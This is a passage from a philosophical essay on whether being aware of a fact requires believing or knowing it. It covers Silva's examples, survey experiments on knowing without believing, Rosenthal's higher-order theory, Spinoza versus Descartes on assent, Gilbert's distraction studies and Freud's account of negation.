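They cannot all be true, because 1 and 2 together imply that nobody can be aware of a fact without believing it. On the orthodox view, 1 and 2 are true and 3 is false. Silva has always accepted 3 but has changed his mind about 1 and 2. In *Beliefless Knowing* (2019) he accepted 1 and concluded that people can know things without believing them. He has since added a note to its abstract saying that he had falsely assumed awareness to be the same as knowledge. In *Awareness and the Substructure of Knowledge* (2023) he accepts 2 and rejects 1, which makes awareness broader than knowledge.

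### One condition or two

In *Knowledge and Awareness* (2015), Clayton Littlejohn holds that being aware of a fact is the same as knowing it. Jennifer Nagel holds the similar view that being aware of a fact is a way of knowing it. Both views fit well with Williamson's claim that knowing is the most general factive attitude, so that anyone who sees, remembers or regrets that something is so also knows it. According to Ted Poston's 2025 review of Silva's book, Silva holds instead that awareness is the most general factive attitude and that knowing is only one kind of awareness.

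Awareness and knowledge are both factive, both require concepts, and neither can depend on luck the way a belief produced by a random pill does. Silva adds that neither word indicates how a person came by the fact, whereas "sees that" and "remembers that" do. It also sounds contradictory to say that a woman knows her father has arrived but is not aware that he has, unless the speaker means that it isn't on her mind.

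However, the contradiction shows only that knowing a fact entails being aware of it. The orthodox view also requires that being aware of a fact entails knowing it, and the features that knowledge and awareness share do not establish this. All rectangles, including squares, have four right angles, but not every rectangle is a square. Silva thinks that, similarly, everyone who knows a fact is aware of it, but someone can be aware of a fact without knowing it.

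He has a general argument that some such wider condition exists. Knowledge is a kind of true belief that is not true by accident. But believing that something is so is only one way of representing it as so. Things can look a certain way to someone who does not believe they are that way, and a conclusion can seem to follow before she accepts it. These representations can also be true without being true by accident, so knowledge is only one kind of non-accidentally true representation.

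This argument is hard to reject if one accepts that knowledge is a kind of belief. But it does not show that English speakers use the word "awareness" for the wider condition. In an earlier paper, Silva (2021) stipulated that he would use the word that way. To show that people already do, he needs examples of people we would naturally call aware of a fact they do not believe.

### A sum, a barn and a numb jaw

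One of Silva's examples is a cautious reasoner who expertly deduces a conclusion he has never considered. It seems to him to follow, but he knows that he sometimes makes mistakes, so he checks his work three times before he believes it. Silva says the reasoner was aware that the conclusion was true before he believed it.

It is not clear that such a person lacks belief. Silva's working test is that someone who is not disposed to assert a claim, act on it or use it as a premise does not believe it. Suppose an accountant adds up a column correctly and gets 4,816. She gets about one sum in fifty wrong, so she intends to add the column again before she enters the total. She would not yet announce the total, but she would give it to her manager if he needed a figure at once, and she could sensibly bet on it at good odds. After one pass she should be about 98 per cent confident. People say they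 believe they locked the front door when they are less confident than that. So the accountant may believe the total is 4,816 and lack only the confidence to stop checking.

Silva could add that she refuses to rely on the figure for any purpose until she has checked it. That makes it more plausible that she has no belief, but less plausible that she is aware of the total. If the figure shows that money is missing and someone asks why she didn't report it at once, she can fairly say that she wasn't yet aware of a shortfall because she was still checking. She was certainly aware that her first attempt had produced 4,816, but she also believed that, so it is not an example of awareness without belief.

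Another example adapts a thought experiment about a region full of fake barns, which look exactly like real ones from the road. Barney is outside any such region, but he has been given some reason to think he might be in one, and then assured that he very probably isn't. He is looking straight at a real barn, and it seems to him to be a barn, but he dwells so much on the remote chance that it is fake that he forms no belief either way. Silva says that Barney nevertheless sees that there is a barn nearby. Since seeing that something is so is a way of being aware of it, Barney is aware of a fact that he does not believe.

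Silva cites John McDowell, John Turri, Duncan Pritchard and Mark Schroeder in support of the claim that a person can see that something is so without believing or knowing it. But the remark he quotes from Turri supports only the part about knowledge. Turri says that a driver who really is among fake barns and happens to look at a genuine one can still see that a barn is there, even if luck prevents him from knowing it. That driver does believe that he is looking at a barn, so his case is evidence against claim 1 but not for claim 3.

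The best reason for accepting Silva's description of Barney is that, when he learns that the region has no fakes, he could say, "So I did see that it was a barn." His eyesight and his ability to recognise barns were working properly, but he didn't trust them. An objector can reply that he saw the barn but did not see that it was one. In Dretske's example, a gardener and a novice see the same flower equally well, but only the gardener sees that it is a daffodil.

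Barney is between the gardener and the novice. He uses his ability to recognise barns, since the building seems to him to be one, but he does not accept that it is. Dretske usually treats awareness of a fact as a kind of belief, which would mean that Barney is not aware that the building is a barn. Dretske's weaker formulation requires only the use of concepts, so it would probably count Barney as aware. The armadillo and burning toast examples give no reason to choose between these formulations, because everyone in them who recognises what is there also believes it is there.

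Ordinary excuses favour the view that being aware of a fact requires believing it. Suppose it begins to hail, Barney stays in the road, and a friend asks why he didn't shelter in the barn. He can answer that he wasn't aware that it was a barn, because he thought it might be a film set. On Silva's account this answer is false, although Barney would still have a good excuse, since he did not believe it was a barn. Silva is right that people use "aware" to criticise and excuse one another, but that practice does not clearly support his account here.

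In a third example, from Peacocke, a dentist's injection leaves a patient with no sensation in his mouth or jaw. When the dentist asks him to open his mouth, the patient can do so, and he is aware that he is opening it even though he cannot feel it. Peacocke says that in such cases it seems to the person that he is doing something, and that this seeming does not depend on belief.

As described, the case shows that someone can be aware of what he is doing without perceiving it, but the patient presumably also believes that he is opening his mouth. Because a seeming does not depend on belief, it could occur without belief, but the case does not show that it does. To test claim 3, we should add that the dentist has warned the patient that the drug sometimes paralyses the jaw, so he suspends judgement about whether his mouth is moving. It still seems to him that he is opening it, and he is. Is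 he aware of it? He would probably say "I think I'm opening it, but I can't tell." This patient is in much the same position as Barney, and anyone who hesitates over one is likely to hesitate over the other.

### "I'm aware of it, but I don't believe it"

The sentence "I am aware that it's raining, but I don't believe it" sounds contradictory, but this does not prove that awareness requires belief. "It's raining, but I don't believe it" sounds just as bad, although both halves could easily be true. The speaker asserts that it is raining and then denies having the belief that her assertion expresses. Because awareness is factive, anyone who says she is aware that it's raining also commits herself to its raining, so her statement sounds contradictory partly for the same reason.

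We can remove this source of trouble by changing the speaker. "It's raining, but Lucy doesn't believe it" sounds fine when someone other than Lucy says it, but "Lucy is aware that it's raining, but she doesn't believe it" still sounds wrong. The speaker isn't denying her own belief, so the conflict must come from what she says about Lucy. This is fairly good evidence for the orthodox view that being aware of a fact requires believing it.

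Silva thinks that people who are aware of a fact normally know it, so a listener would expect Lucy to believe that it is raining. But a remark about an exception usually sounds acceptable once the speaker explains it. "The shop is open, but it isn't selling anything" is puzzling until we hear that the till has broken. An explanation helps less with Barney. "Barney is aware that it's a barn, but he doesn't believe it because he's worried about fakes" still sounds as if the speaker meant to say "Barney can see the barn, but he doesn't believe it's real." Readers may disagree, and philosophers with a theory to defend are not the best judges.

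There is also something wrong with saying that Barney is ignorant of the barn's presence, as though he had been looking the other way. In *Ignorance and Awareness*, Silva and Siscoe argue that ignorance of a fact is a lack of awareness of it, rather than a lack of knowledge or true belief. If so, anyone who is not ignorant of a fact is aware of it. In *The Ignorance Dilemma and Awareness-First Epistemology* (2025), Silva makes a related argument based on cases in which people neither know a fact nor are ignorant of it.

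The holder of a losing lottery ticket may be one of them. Many philosophers deny that she can know her ticket has lost before she hears the result, however long the odds were. But she expects it to have lost and the result won't surprise her, so it seems harsh to call her ignorant. If she is aware that it has lost, then claim 1 is false. Claim 3 does not follow, however, because most ticket-holders in her position do believe that they have lost. And if neither "aware" nor "ignorant" fits Barney well, perhaps some people are neither aware nor ignorant of a fact.

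### Can awareness come in degrees?

People say that they are slightly, very or fully aware that something is so, and that they are more aware of one danger than of another. *Awareness by Degree* gives examples from newspapers, including one of a journalist who was only slightly aware that a man she had known for years wrote musicals. But in English we can't say that Lucy somewhat knows that smoking causes cancer, or that she knows that it's raining more than she knows that it's hailing. Lucy can slightly regret that she left school, so the reason isn't that "know" is a verb.

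Lucy can know very well that smoking causes cancer, but *Awareness by Degree* offers two explanations of "very well" that do not imply degrees of knowledge. Julien Dutant suggests that "well" introduces a separate scale of quality. An article can be completely written without being well written, and Lucy may likewise acquire better evidence for something she already knows. Jason Stanley suggests that "very well" just adds emphasis, which would explain why nobody says that Lucy knows it poorly, or that she knows it but doesn't know it well.

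Even if awareness comes in degrees and knowledge does not, it doesn't follow that they are different conditions. A glass can be more or less full, but it is either full to the brim or not. Similarly, someone who agrees with Littlejohn could say that knowing a fact is being completely aware of it. *Awareness by Degree* presents this idea as attractive and argues that knowledge requires complete awareness. But it leaves open whether complete awareness is enough for knowledge, partly because awareness may not require belief, and suggests that complete awareness may only put someone in a position to know.

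To find out what degrees of awareness measure, the paper describes four people and a noise that a janitor made by bumping into the wall of a supply closet. Noel saw him do it and knows what caused the noise. Susan saw it too, but psychologists have told her, falsely, that she had a 65 per cent chance of receiving a pill that distorts sight and hearing, so she does not believe what she seems to have seen. Bart heard the noise from his office next door and knows that either a person or a falling stack of supplies could have caused it. Carl lives on the other side of the world and has never heard of the closet. Carl is the least aware that a person caused the noise, followed by Bart, Susan and Noel. Each has stronger reasons than the one before to believe that a person did it, and the janitor's bump gave Bart, Susan and Noel their reasons.

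Bart is somewhat aware of the fact, but not enough to count as aware of it. If he did count as aware of it, he could infer from it that no supplies had fallen and so become aware of that too, which is absurd because he has no evidence about which of the two things happened. On this view, awareness is like wetness. A slightly moist towel is wet to some degree, but in most situations we would not call it wet, and a towel can be wet without being wet through. *Awareness by Degree* suggests that people can similarly be aware of a fact without being completely aware of it. For example, a man with severe cramps may say he was aware that something was seriously wrong with his stomach, but not completely aware of it until a test showed an ulcer.

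Susan would be in this region, and she does not believe the fact. But *Awareness by Degree* concedes that a critic could describe her as only somewhat aware, and it claims only a slight advantage for its own description. The critic's description also suits Barney. It explains why we hesitate to call him either aware or ignorant, and it does not require him to be aware, without qualification, of something he does not believe.

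Phrases about degrees of awareness do not all measure the same thing. *Awareness by Degree* gives the example of a person who becomes more aware every day that smoking makes it difficult to breathe. She may well have known this for years, but she now notices it more often or gives it more weight, which is closer to Hacker's notion of being conscious of a fact. If knowledge required complete awareness in this sense, she could not have known it all along. When the journalist said that she was slightly aware of the musicals, by contrast, she probably meant that she had picked up a hint or two. So the claim that knowledge requires complete awareness is plausible only if the degrees measure how good a person's grounds are, but "very aware" often measures how much a person is thinking about something.

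Belief also comes in degrees, since Lucy can believe something strongly or weakly. The fact that awareness comes in degrees therefore gives no reason to distinguish it from belief, even if it distinguishes awareness from knowledge.

### Silva's definition

Silva defines awareness of a fact as a true representation of it that a person has because they exercised a sufficiently reliable ability to form true representations. Knowledge requires more, namely a belief that the person holds for sufficient reasons and that could not easily have been false.

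To show how being aware of a fact differs from knowing it, Silva describes Zenen, who lives with Craig and cannot tell him from his twin, Brian. Brian lives in France and visits once a year, always without warning. Today Zenen looks at Craig and believes, correctly, that Craig is in the house. But Brian has just arrived, and if Zenen had looked out of the window, he would have taken Brian for Craig and concluded that Craig was outside. Silva thinks that Zenen is aware that Craig is in the house, since he recognised him with an ability that works nearly every day of the year, but does not know it, because he could easily have been mistaken about where Craig was.

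On this definition, the cook was aware of the allergy all week. Her memory represented the allergy truly, and she had acquired that memory by understanding and trusting what a friend told her. The definition also excludes the case of the lucky pill, because no ability of the person who takes it explains why the resulting belief is true.

However, it may include too much. When a masked nine prepares someone's right hand to answer "larger than five", part of her brain represents the number correctly because her visual system is reliable. Yet she says she saw nothing, and it would be strange to call her aware that a nine had appeared. Silva can reply that awareness of a fact requires concepts and that the representation must belong to the person, not just to part of her brain. That is reasonable, but he must then explain what makes a representation hers. If it is hers because she is disposed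 to assert it, act on it and reason from it, then by his own working test it is hard to see how she could fail to believe it.

Silva can avoid this result by saying that something need only seem true to her, as the building seems to Barney to be a barn. But most people expect more than a reliable seeming when they call someone aware of a fact, as Barney's excuse in the hailstorm shows. Silva has described a real condition that may matter a good deal for how people acquire beliefs, but it is doubtful that this condition should be called "awareness".

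### The unconfident examinee

Philosophers who reject claim 2 have a different argument. In 1966, Colin Radford described a student, Jean, who is sure he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, he gives several correct answers, including the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, but he thinks he is guessing. His success surprises him, and he concludes that he knows some history after all. Radford held that Jean knew that Elizabeth died in 1603 but did not believe it. Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory, Radford answered that perhaps it was clear, and the debate made no progress for decades.

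Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel surveyed people outside philosophy for *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2011 manuscript, published in 2013). They gave short stories to passers-by on a university campus in Wisconsin. Each person read one story and answered one question, about either what the main character knew or what she believed, and 30 people answered each question. In their version of Radford's case, Kate has studied the date of the queen's death many times. She panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left, decides she will have to guess, and writes "1603".

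| Story | Said the character knew | Said the character believed |
|---|---|---|
| Kate, who thinks that she is guessing the date | 87% | 37% |
| A driver who forgets that a bridge is closed and heads for it | 67% | 50% |
| A professor who affirms that athletes are as able as other students but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
| A woman who has just seen a horror film about creatures in taps and panics when a friend turns one on | 83% | 30% |
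| A husband who refuses to admit that his wife is unfaithful | 87% | 67% |

The driver's case is very similar to the cook's. He read the day before that the bridge was closed, but it has slipped his mind while he listens to music. Two thirds of the people asked said he knew the bridge was closed, but only half said he believed it. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance, as could the difference in the husband's case.

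Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel claim only that philosophers may no longer treat it as obvious that knowledge requires belief. They do not conclude that knowledge can occur without belief just because many people say so. When they asked 40 people the question in general terms, 21 said that someone could know a thing without believing it. They also suggest that a theory based on Ryle's contrast between knowing as a capacity and believing as a tendency could explain the answers. On this theory, Kate has the capacity to get the date right, but her panic interferes with the tendency to think and act accordingly.

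The theory fits the professor's case better than the cook's or the driver's. A tendency can survive a single lapse, just as a punctual man can miss a train. If the cook would avoid nuts on most occasions, forgetting the allergy once does not show that she lacked the belief.

### Did Kate still believe it?

David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer think Kate believed all along that the queen died in 1603. In *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (2012), a draft of an article published in 2013, they distinguish consciously endorsing a thought from having information stored in the mind. Kate does not endorse the date, but she still has it stored, and it guides her answer when she "guesses". They compare her belief to the fragility of a carefully packaged glass, which remains fragile even if it does not break when someone strikes the package. Similarly, panic temporarily prevents Kate from expressing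 a belief she still has.

They first repeated the survey with a stricter design, asking each person about both knowledge and belief. Of 35 people, 18 said that Kate knew the date but did not believe it, which confirmed the earlier result. They then reworded the belief question to explain that Kate would count as still believing the date if it was stored in her mind, even if she could not retrieve it. This time only 9 of 46 people said that Kate knew without believing, and 28 said that she both knew and believed.

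The new wording almost guarantees this answer, because anyone who thinks that Kate learnt the date and still knows it will agree that the information is somewhere in her mind. Concluding that she believes it means assuming that stored information is enough for belief, which Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel dispute.

Rose and Schaffer anticipated this worry and tried a subtler method. They added a student called Dave, who had studied as hard as Kate but overslept and missed the exam. People were first asked whether Dave, though asleep, believed that the queen died in 1603, and 83 per cent said yes. They then answered the original question about Kate, with no explanation of "believe". This time 25 of 53 said she both knew and believed, and 10 said she knew without believing. The story about the frightened film-watcher gave similar results with both methods.

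This is better evidence, since the only change was which sense of "believe" people had in mind when they considered Kate's case. It supports the view that the word has a standing sense, and that most people who think Kate knows the date will say she believes it in that sense. But 10 of the 35 people who said she knew still denied that she believed. They may have kept to the other sense of the word, or they may have thought that knowledge does not require standing belief.

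Rose and Schaffer explain the prejudiced professor differently. They suspect people say she knows better because they want to blame her. When they replaced her with an absent-minded professor who thinks on reflection that it is Saturday but behaves as if it were Wednesday, the number who attributed knowledge fell from 32 of 42 to 22 of 43, and the number who attributed belief rose from 8 to 17. Blame may account for some of this, but the stories also differ in other ways, since the prejudiced professor goes on treating athletes as less able after seeing strong evidence that they are not, while the absent-minded one is merely muddled about the day.

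Researchers still disagree. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four further studies and argues that philosophers should not assume that knowledge requires belief. A larger and more recent experiment suggests that it does. In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues asked 1,295 Americans to judge whether a man called Steve knew various claims about astrophysics and climate change. They varied whether the claim was true, how good Steve's evidence was and whether he was confident or uncertain. Uncertainty reduced the share who said he knew by about 42 percentage points, more than either of the other factors did. When the claim was true and Steve had strong evidence but was uncertain, only about a quarter said he knew it.

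Steve therefore did much worse than Kate, perhaps because readers have a reason to discount Kate's doubts. She recited the date to a friend a few hours earlier, and panic has made her forget it. Steve's uncertainty has no such explanation. Uncertainty is also not the same as lacking belief, as the accountant's case showed. And more than half of the participants said that Steve knew false claims when he was confident of them, so some of them were probably using "know" to mean little more than "be sure". Results like these are a poor basis for deciding whether knowledge strictly requires belief.

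All these surveys were about knowing, not being aware. Kate's case is awkward for anyone who holds that knowing a fact always involves awareness of it. If she knows the date, then on both Littlejohn's view and Silva's she is aware, as she writes it down, that the queen died in 1603. Yet she would say she has no idea when the queen died. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the date is available in her memory but not accessible in the way that would let her recognise it as something she has learnt. The cook is easier to describe as aware, because a simple question would have brought the allergy to mind.

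### The cook who doubts

The cook has believed for a week that her guest is allergic, and she doubts it only for the few seconds in which she hesitates over the jar. If Rose and Schaffer are right about Kate, the cook keeps her standing belief during those seconds and only fails to endorse it. The orthodox view can then allow that she is aware of the allergy while she doubts it, because the view requires only standing belief. A momentary doubt about something remembered is therefore a poor test of claim 3. Silva's examples avoid this problem because the reasoner and Barney encounter their facts for the first time, so neither has an earlier belief that could persist while he doubts.

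The case is more revealing if the doubt lasts longer. Suppose that by Tuesday the cook had persuaded herself that the friend with the allergy must be someone else, and had planned the menu accordingly. On Saturday, as she opens the jar, it seems to her again that this guest is the one who can't eat nuts, but she dismisses the thought. Sven Bernecker has argued that people can remember that something is so without believing it, and he could say that she remembers the guest's allergy. By Silva's definition she is aware of it, since her true impression comes from a memory that is working properly. But if the guest's sister accused her of having been aware of it, the cook could reply that she had thought it was someone else. The sister might then rightly call her careless for not checking, but would find it harder to insist that the cook had been aware of the allergy all the same.

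## Whether bringing a fact to mind requires affirming it

As the cook hesitates over the jar, she may wonder whether her guest is allergic to nuts, or suppose that he is to work out what she could serve instead. She may also judge that he is, or tell her husband so. She has the same thing in mind in all four cases, but she affirms it only when she judges or says that he is allergic.

The logician Gottlob Frege drew similar distinctions in "The Thought" (1918), where he separated grasping a thought, recognising that it is true, and making that recognition public. Geach later pointed out that reasoning requires us to be able to grasp a thought without affirming it. Someone who says "If he's allergic, I can't use almonds" does not claim that he is allergic. If she also affirms "He's allergic", she can conclude that she can't use almonds, but only because "he's allergic" means the same in both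 statements.

Anyone who holds that awareness of a fact requires affirming it must say whether affirming means having a standing belief, making a judgement at the time or stating the fact openly. These are different things. A liar states what he does not judge to be true, people make many judgements that they never say aloud, and the cook's standing belief needed neither a new judgement nor a statement.

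### Rosenthal's requirement

Rosenthal's theory of consciousness offers a reason to think that some kind of affirming is necessary. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008), in the Scholarpedia article *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, argue for it roughly as follows:

1. Perceptions, thoughts and feelings sometimes occur without being conscious, as in masked priming.
2. A mental state is conscious only if the person is conscious of being in it. Nobody would call a feeling conscious if the person who had it were wholly unaware of it.
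3. A person can be conscious of something either by perceiving it or by having a thought of it as present.
4. People do not perceive their own mental states. Perceiving always involves sensory qualities, and a person who is aware of her headache finds only the qualities of the headache, not a second set that belongs to her awareness of it.
5. So a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought that she is in it.

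To be suitable, the thought must be occurrent (a readiness to have it, as in Carruthers's version, is not enough) and must not seem to her to rest on inference. It must also be assertoric, which means it must affirm that she is in the state. Lane and Liang (2008), in *Higher-Order Thought and the Problem of Radical Confabulation*, explain that this rules out merely imagining, hoping or desiring that one is in the state, or wondering whether one is. Rosenthal once also required the state to cause the thought, but he later dropped this condition, as Marchesi (2021) notes in *A heterodox defense of the actualist higher-order thought theory*.

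Rosenthal and Weisberg state the requirement generally, saying that doubting or wondering about something does not make a person conscious of it. They use this against Franz Brentano, who held that each conscious state includes an awareness of itself. Suppose the cook consciously doubts that her guest is allergic. Her doubt affirms nothing, but to be conscious of the doubt she must affirm that she is doubting. Rosenthal and Weisberg hold that a single state cannot have two attitudes, so the affirmation must belong to a separate thought.

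That last premise is open to question. Someone who regrets having been rude accepts that she was rude and wishes that she had not been, and it is not obvious that her regret must be two states. But even if Brentano was right, the example shows that a person can consciously doubt something while affirming only a fact about her own mind, so having a conscious doubt does not by itself make the cook conscious of the allergy.

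### From mental states to facts

The requirement is also plausible for things outside the mind. A man who wonders whether there is a burglar downstairs is not thereby conscious of a burglar, even if there is one. A further argument applies to facts. Wondering whether the guest is allergic is the same as wondering whether he is not. If wondering were enough to make the cook conscious that he is allergic, nothing in her mind would favour that answer over the other, and only his actually being allergic would settle which one was present to her. Supposing does favour one answer, but people can suppose what they know to be false as easily as what they know to be true.

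This argument shows that asking a question is not enough, but it does not show that the missing element is a judgement. The workshop speaker keeps taking the shortage of time into account between one judgement that time is short and the next. If Barney's perceptual impression that he is looking at a barn counts as assertoric, Silva could accept Rosenthal's requirement and still deny that awareness requires belief.

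Other parts of the theory do not apply to facts at all. One is the requirement that awareness seem direct, which explains when a feeling is conscious but not when a person is conscious of a fact. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in a newer article also called *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, describe a person who learns from someone he trusts that he is jealous. He may then be aware that he is jealous without his jealousy becoming conscious, because his awareness seems to him to come from what he was told. The cook also learned about the allergy from someone else, but she can still be conscious of that fact.

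Marchesi points out that Rosenthal also uses "aware of" in a way that is not factive, meaning that a person can be aware of something that does not exist. Nobody can be aware of a fact in that way, so an affirming thought is at most necessary for awareness of a fact, not sufficient.

### A thought about a state that does not exist

The non-factive usage leads to the main objection to Rosenthal's theory. Raymont (2005), in *From HOTs to Self-Representing States*, considers a woman who has the thought that she is seeing something blue but is in no such visual state. Rosenthal accepts that she could not tell this apart from actually seeing blue, because how a state seems to her depends on how her thought represents it. Raymont argues that she must then be in some conscious state, since things seem to her exactly as they do to someone who sees blue. But that state cannot be her seeing of blue,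 which does not exist, or her thought, which the theory counts as unconscious because she has no further thought about it. The theory therefore seems to imply both that she is in a conscious state and that she is not.

Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that a conscious state need not exist. Macbeth is in a sense aware of a dagger that isn't there, and this awareness explains how things seem to him. Similarly, they hold, being in a conscious state is a matter of how a person's mental life appears to her. They add that such appearances are sometimes wrong. In studies of change blindness, people fail to notice an obvious change in an object and still take themselves to see it as it was, although there is evidence that their visual system has registered the change.

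Lane and Liang discuss another of Rosenthal's examples, in which dental patients seem to feel pain although an anaesthetic or nerve damage makes pain impossible. Rosenthal proposes that they feel the vibration of the drill, are frightened, and misrepresent what they feel as pain. The patients do have some sensation, so their thought is not quite without an object. But Lane and Liang doubt that vibration and fear are enough like pain for the thought to be simply a mistaken description of them.

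The Macbeth comparison is also less helpful than it looks. It explains how a dagger can seem to be there, but nobody concludes that the dagger has some special way of existing. Raymont similarly argues that a real headache makes a person take an aspirin, while a headache that does not exist cannot make anyone do anything. Rosenthal says the thought about the headache causes the behavior. Raymont replies that a thought that feels just like a headache and makes a person take an aspirin is arguably a headache. Marchesi mentions a simple repair, requiring the thought to be true. The theory then avoids the contradiction, but it has to say that of two people to whom everything seems the same, only one is in a conscious state.

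A truth requirement is much easier to accept for awareness of facts, because "aware that" is factive anyway. Someone who firmly but falsely judges that something is so only seems to herself to be aware of a fact.

### Descartes and Spinoza on assent

Rosenthal assumes that people can have something in mind without affirming it, and says only that this does not make them conscious of it. Descartes made the same assumption. In the fourth of his *Meditations* (1641), he holds that the understanding presents ideas and a separate faculty, the will, affirms or denies them. He explains mistakes by saying that the will reaches further than the understanding, so people can assent to things they do not clearly understand, though they can avoid this by withholding assent. On this view, the cook can fully understand the thought that her guest is allergic before taking any position on it.

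Spinoza rejected this account in the second part of his *Ethics* (1677). He holds that having an idea already involves affirming something, without a separate act of will. To have an idea of a triangle, for instance, is to affirm something of the triangle. In his best-known example, to imagine a winged horse is to affirm wings of a horse, and a person who had nothing else in mind would take the winged horse to be there. An adult does not, because she also has ideas that exclude its existence. Spinoza accepts that people suspend judgement, but he thinks that doing so is perceiving that one does not understand the matter well enough, rather than an act of will.

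If Spinoza is right, the cook affirms the allergy as soon as she thinks of it, unless another idea stops her. In this case one does, because she remembers having two friends she could be confusing. Spinoza and Descartes can therefore both describe her hesitation. They disagree about what would happen if she had no reason to hesitate, since Descartes thinks she would still have to do something more to assent.

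### Gilbert's distracted readers

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested this disagreement experimentally. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* compares the mind to a library that must keep fiction separate from non-fiction. In a Cartesian library, the staff put red labels on fiction and blue labels on non-fiction, so an unlabelled book is one that nobody has checked. In a Spinozan library, they label only the fiction, which saves work but makes a newly arrived novel look like non-fiction. Both systems give the right answers when the staff have time to finish. If someone interrupts them, some novels in the Spinozan library will pass for non-fiction, but no non-fiction will pass for a novel.

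In the first study, 35 students tried to learn words they believed were Hopi. A computer showed them sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each, usually followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded three quarters of a second after this word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could. Later, the students had to say which sentences had been true. In the second study, women watched videos of smiling men and learnt, either before or after each face appeared, whether the man was really happy. The interruption was harder in this study because the women had to decide whether a tone was high or low.

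| Correct answers later | True, no interruption | True, interrupted | False, no interruption | False, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 55% | 58% | 55% | 35% |
| Smiling faces | 60% | 65% | 65% | 35% |

Interrupting students damaged their memory only for false sentences, as the Spinozan model predicts. Gilbert and colleagues checked whether the students were guessing "true" when they had forgotten a sentence. The students called 8 per cent of sentences that had never appeared false and only 3 per cent true, so they had no habit of guessing "true". In a third study, people learnt facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. Merely reading a false sentence about glarks made them more likely to call it true later.

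The results for the words are less favourable to the Spinozan model than the table suggests. Students called interrupted true sentences true 58 per cent of the time. If they had stored interrupted false sentences in the same way, they should have called those true about as often, but they did so only 33 per cent of the time. Gilbert and colleagues could answer that quickly pressing a button did not always interrupt the students' thinking. The results for the faces fit the model better, but each woman saw only two interrupted insincere faces, one with the warning beforehand and one with it afterwards. The finding that a warning did not help therefore rests on very few answers.

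Both studies also measured what people remembered afterwards, not what they believed while reading. A later experiment, reported in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993) by Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone, came closer to measuring belief by asking people to recommend prison terms. They read reports about a criminal that contained false statements, some making the crime seem worse and others excusing it. According to the online essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, the statements were labeled as false. People who could concentrate recommended about 7 years after the damaging statements and 6 after the excusing ones. Those who had to watch for the digit 5 in a moving string of numbers while they read recommended 5.8 years after the excusing statements and nearly twice as long after the damaging ones. So statements labeled as false influenced the distracted readers' decisions,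 although this does not show that those readers had consciously judged the statements to be true.

### Studies that limit the effect

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that Gilbert got his results because knowing his statements were false suggested little about what was true. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor, for example, tells you almost nothing about what a twyrin is. You can only remember the false statement by storing it with a note that it is false, and an interruption can easily separate the two. But if you learn it is false that George owns a television, you can immediately picture an unusual man who perhaps prefers books.

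In one experiment, 20 Princeton students saw faces with statements about each person, and were sometimes interrupted by a tone they had to classify as high or low. When a statement was uninformative if false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", interruption made students worse at remembering that it was false, as Gilbert had found. When a statement was informative if false, interruption made no difference to how well they remembered this. The Spinozan model, as Gilbert states it, applies to everything people understand, so it does not predict this exception.

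Their second experiment included statements whose truth the 16 participants did not yet know. After reading, for example, that a man thinks things turn out for the best, participants had to decide as fast as possible whether a string of letters such as "optimist" was a word. They decided faster when the experimenters had labelled the statement true than when the experimenters had labelled it false or had not yet labelled it. If people accept whatever they read, decisions after unlabelled statements should have been as fast as those after statements labelled true. A defender of Gilbert could say that the label "true" strengthened an existing acceptance. That is possible, but the initial acceptance would then be weaker than a belief usually is.

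In *Spinoza's Error*, Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) had people study trivia statements from three sources, one always right, one always wrong and one right half the time. Some participants knew in advance how reliable each source was. They later remembered which statements came from the first two sources better than the other participants did, and did equally well for both, but they had no advantage with the third. We would expect this if people label truths as well as falsehoods. In *Plausibility Matters*, Vorms, Harris, Topf and Hahn (2022) repeated the study of invented words with statements that varied in plausibility. When the statements were implausible, the bias towards "true" disappeared, and interrupted participants tended to treat them as false.

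This last result counts against Gilbert's version of Spinoza more than against Spinoza's own view. Gilbert and colleagues hold that people first accept every idea and then reject some of them. The *Ethics* says that having an idea involves affirming it unless the person has other ideas that exclude it, and someone who reads an implausible statement has such ideas from the start. The experiments do not refute this weaker view. They also suggest that people often accept what they read as true when they know nothing that counts against it and are too busy to check.

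Even Gilbert's stronger claim would show only that the cook accepted for an instant that there was an allergy, then withdrew her acceptance. While she doubts it, the thought is still in her mind, but she no longer affirms it.

### Patients who know and say no

Freud described people who have a fact in mind and deny it. In "Negation" (1925), a patient who has dreamt of a woman tells his analyst that, whoever she is, she is not his mother, though nobody had suggested that she was. Freud concludes that she is his mother, and that the thought could become conscious only if the patient denied it. He compares the "no" to a mark of origin such as "Made in Germany".

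An obvious complaint about this method of interpretation is that no answer could count against the analyst's idea, since "yes" and "no" both confirm it. Freud replied in "Constructions in Analysis" (1937) that neither answer is worth much alone and that the analyst should look for indirect evidence, such as new memories. It is doubtful that this is a sufficient safeguard. But if Freud is right in this case, and the patient in some sense knows whom he dreamt of, then the patient has the fact in mind, since he must understand the thought that it was his mother in order to deny it. He does not affirm it in a judgement or a statement, because he judges and states the opposite.

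Freud adds that an analyst can sometimes overcome the denial and bring the patient to fully accept the repressed thought intellectually, yet the repression remains. He had noticed this early in his career. In "On Beginning the Treatment" (1913), he recalls a girl whose mother had told him about an experience behind the girl's hysterical attacks. Each time he repeated the story to the girl, she had another attack and then forgot the story again. In an earlier paper, he remarked that telling patients what they have repressed does as much for their symptoms as handing out menus in a famine does for hunger.

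"The Unconscious" (1915) offers the explanation that a patient who has been told what he has repressed remembers it in two forms, consciously as the analyst's words and unconsciously as the experience itself. Nothing changes until he connects the two. The students who did not connect the general's story with the tumour were in a slightly similar position, but they had only failed to see a likeness, while Freud thinks something in the patient resists the connection.

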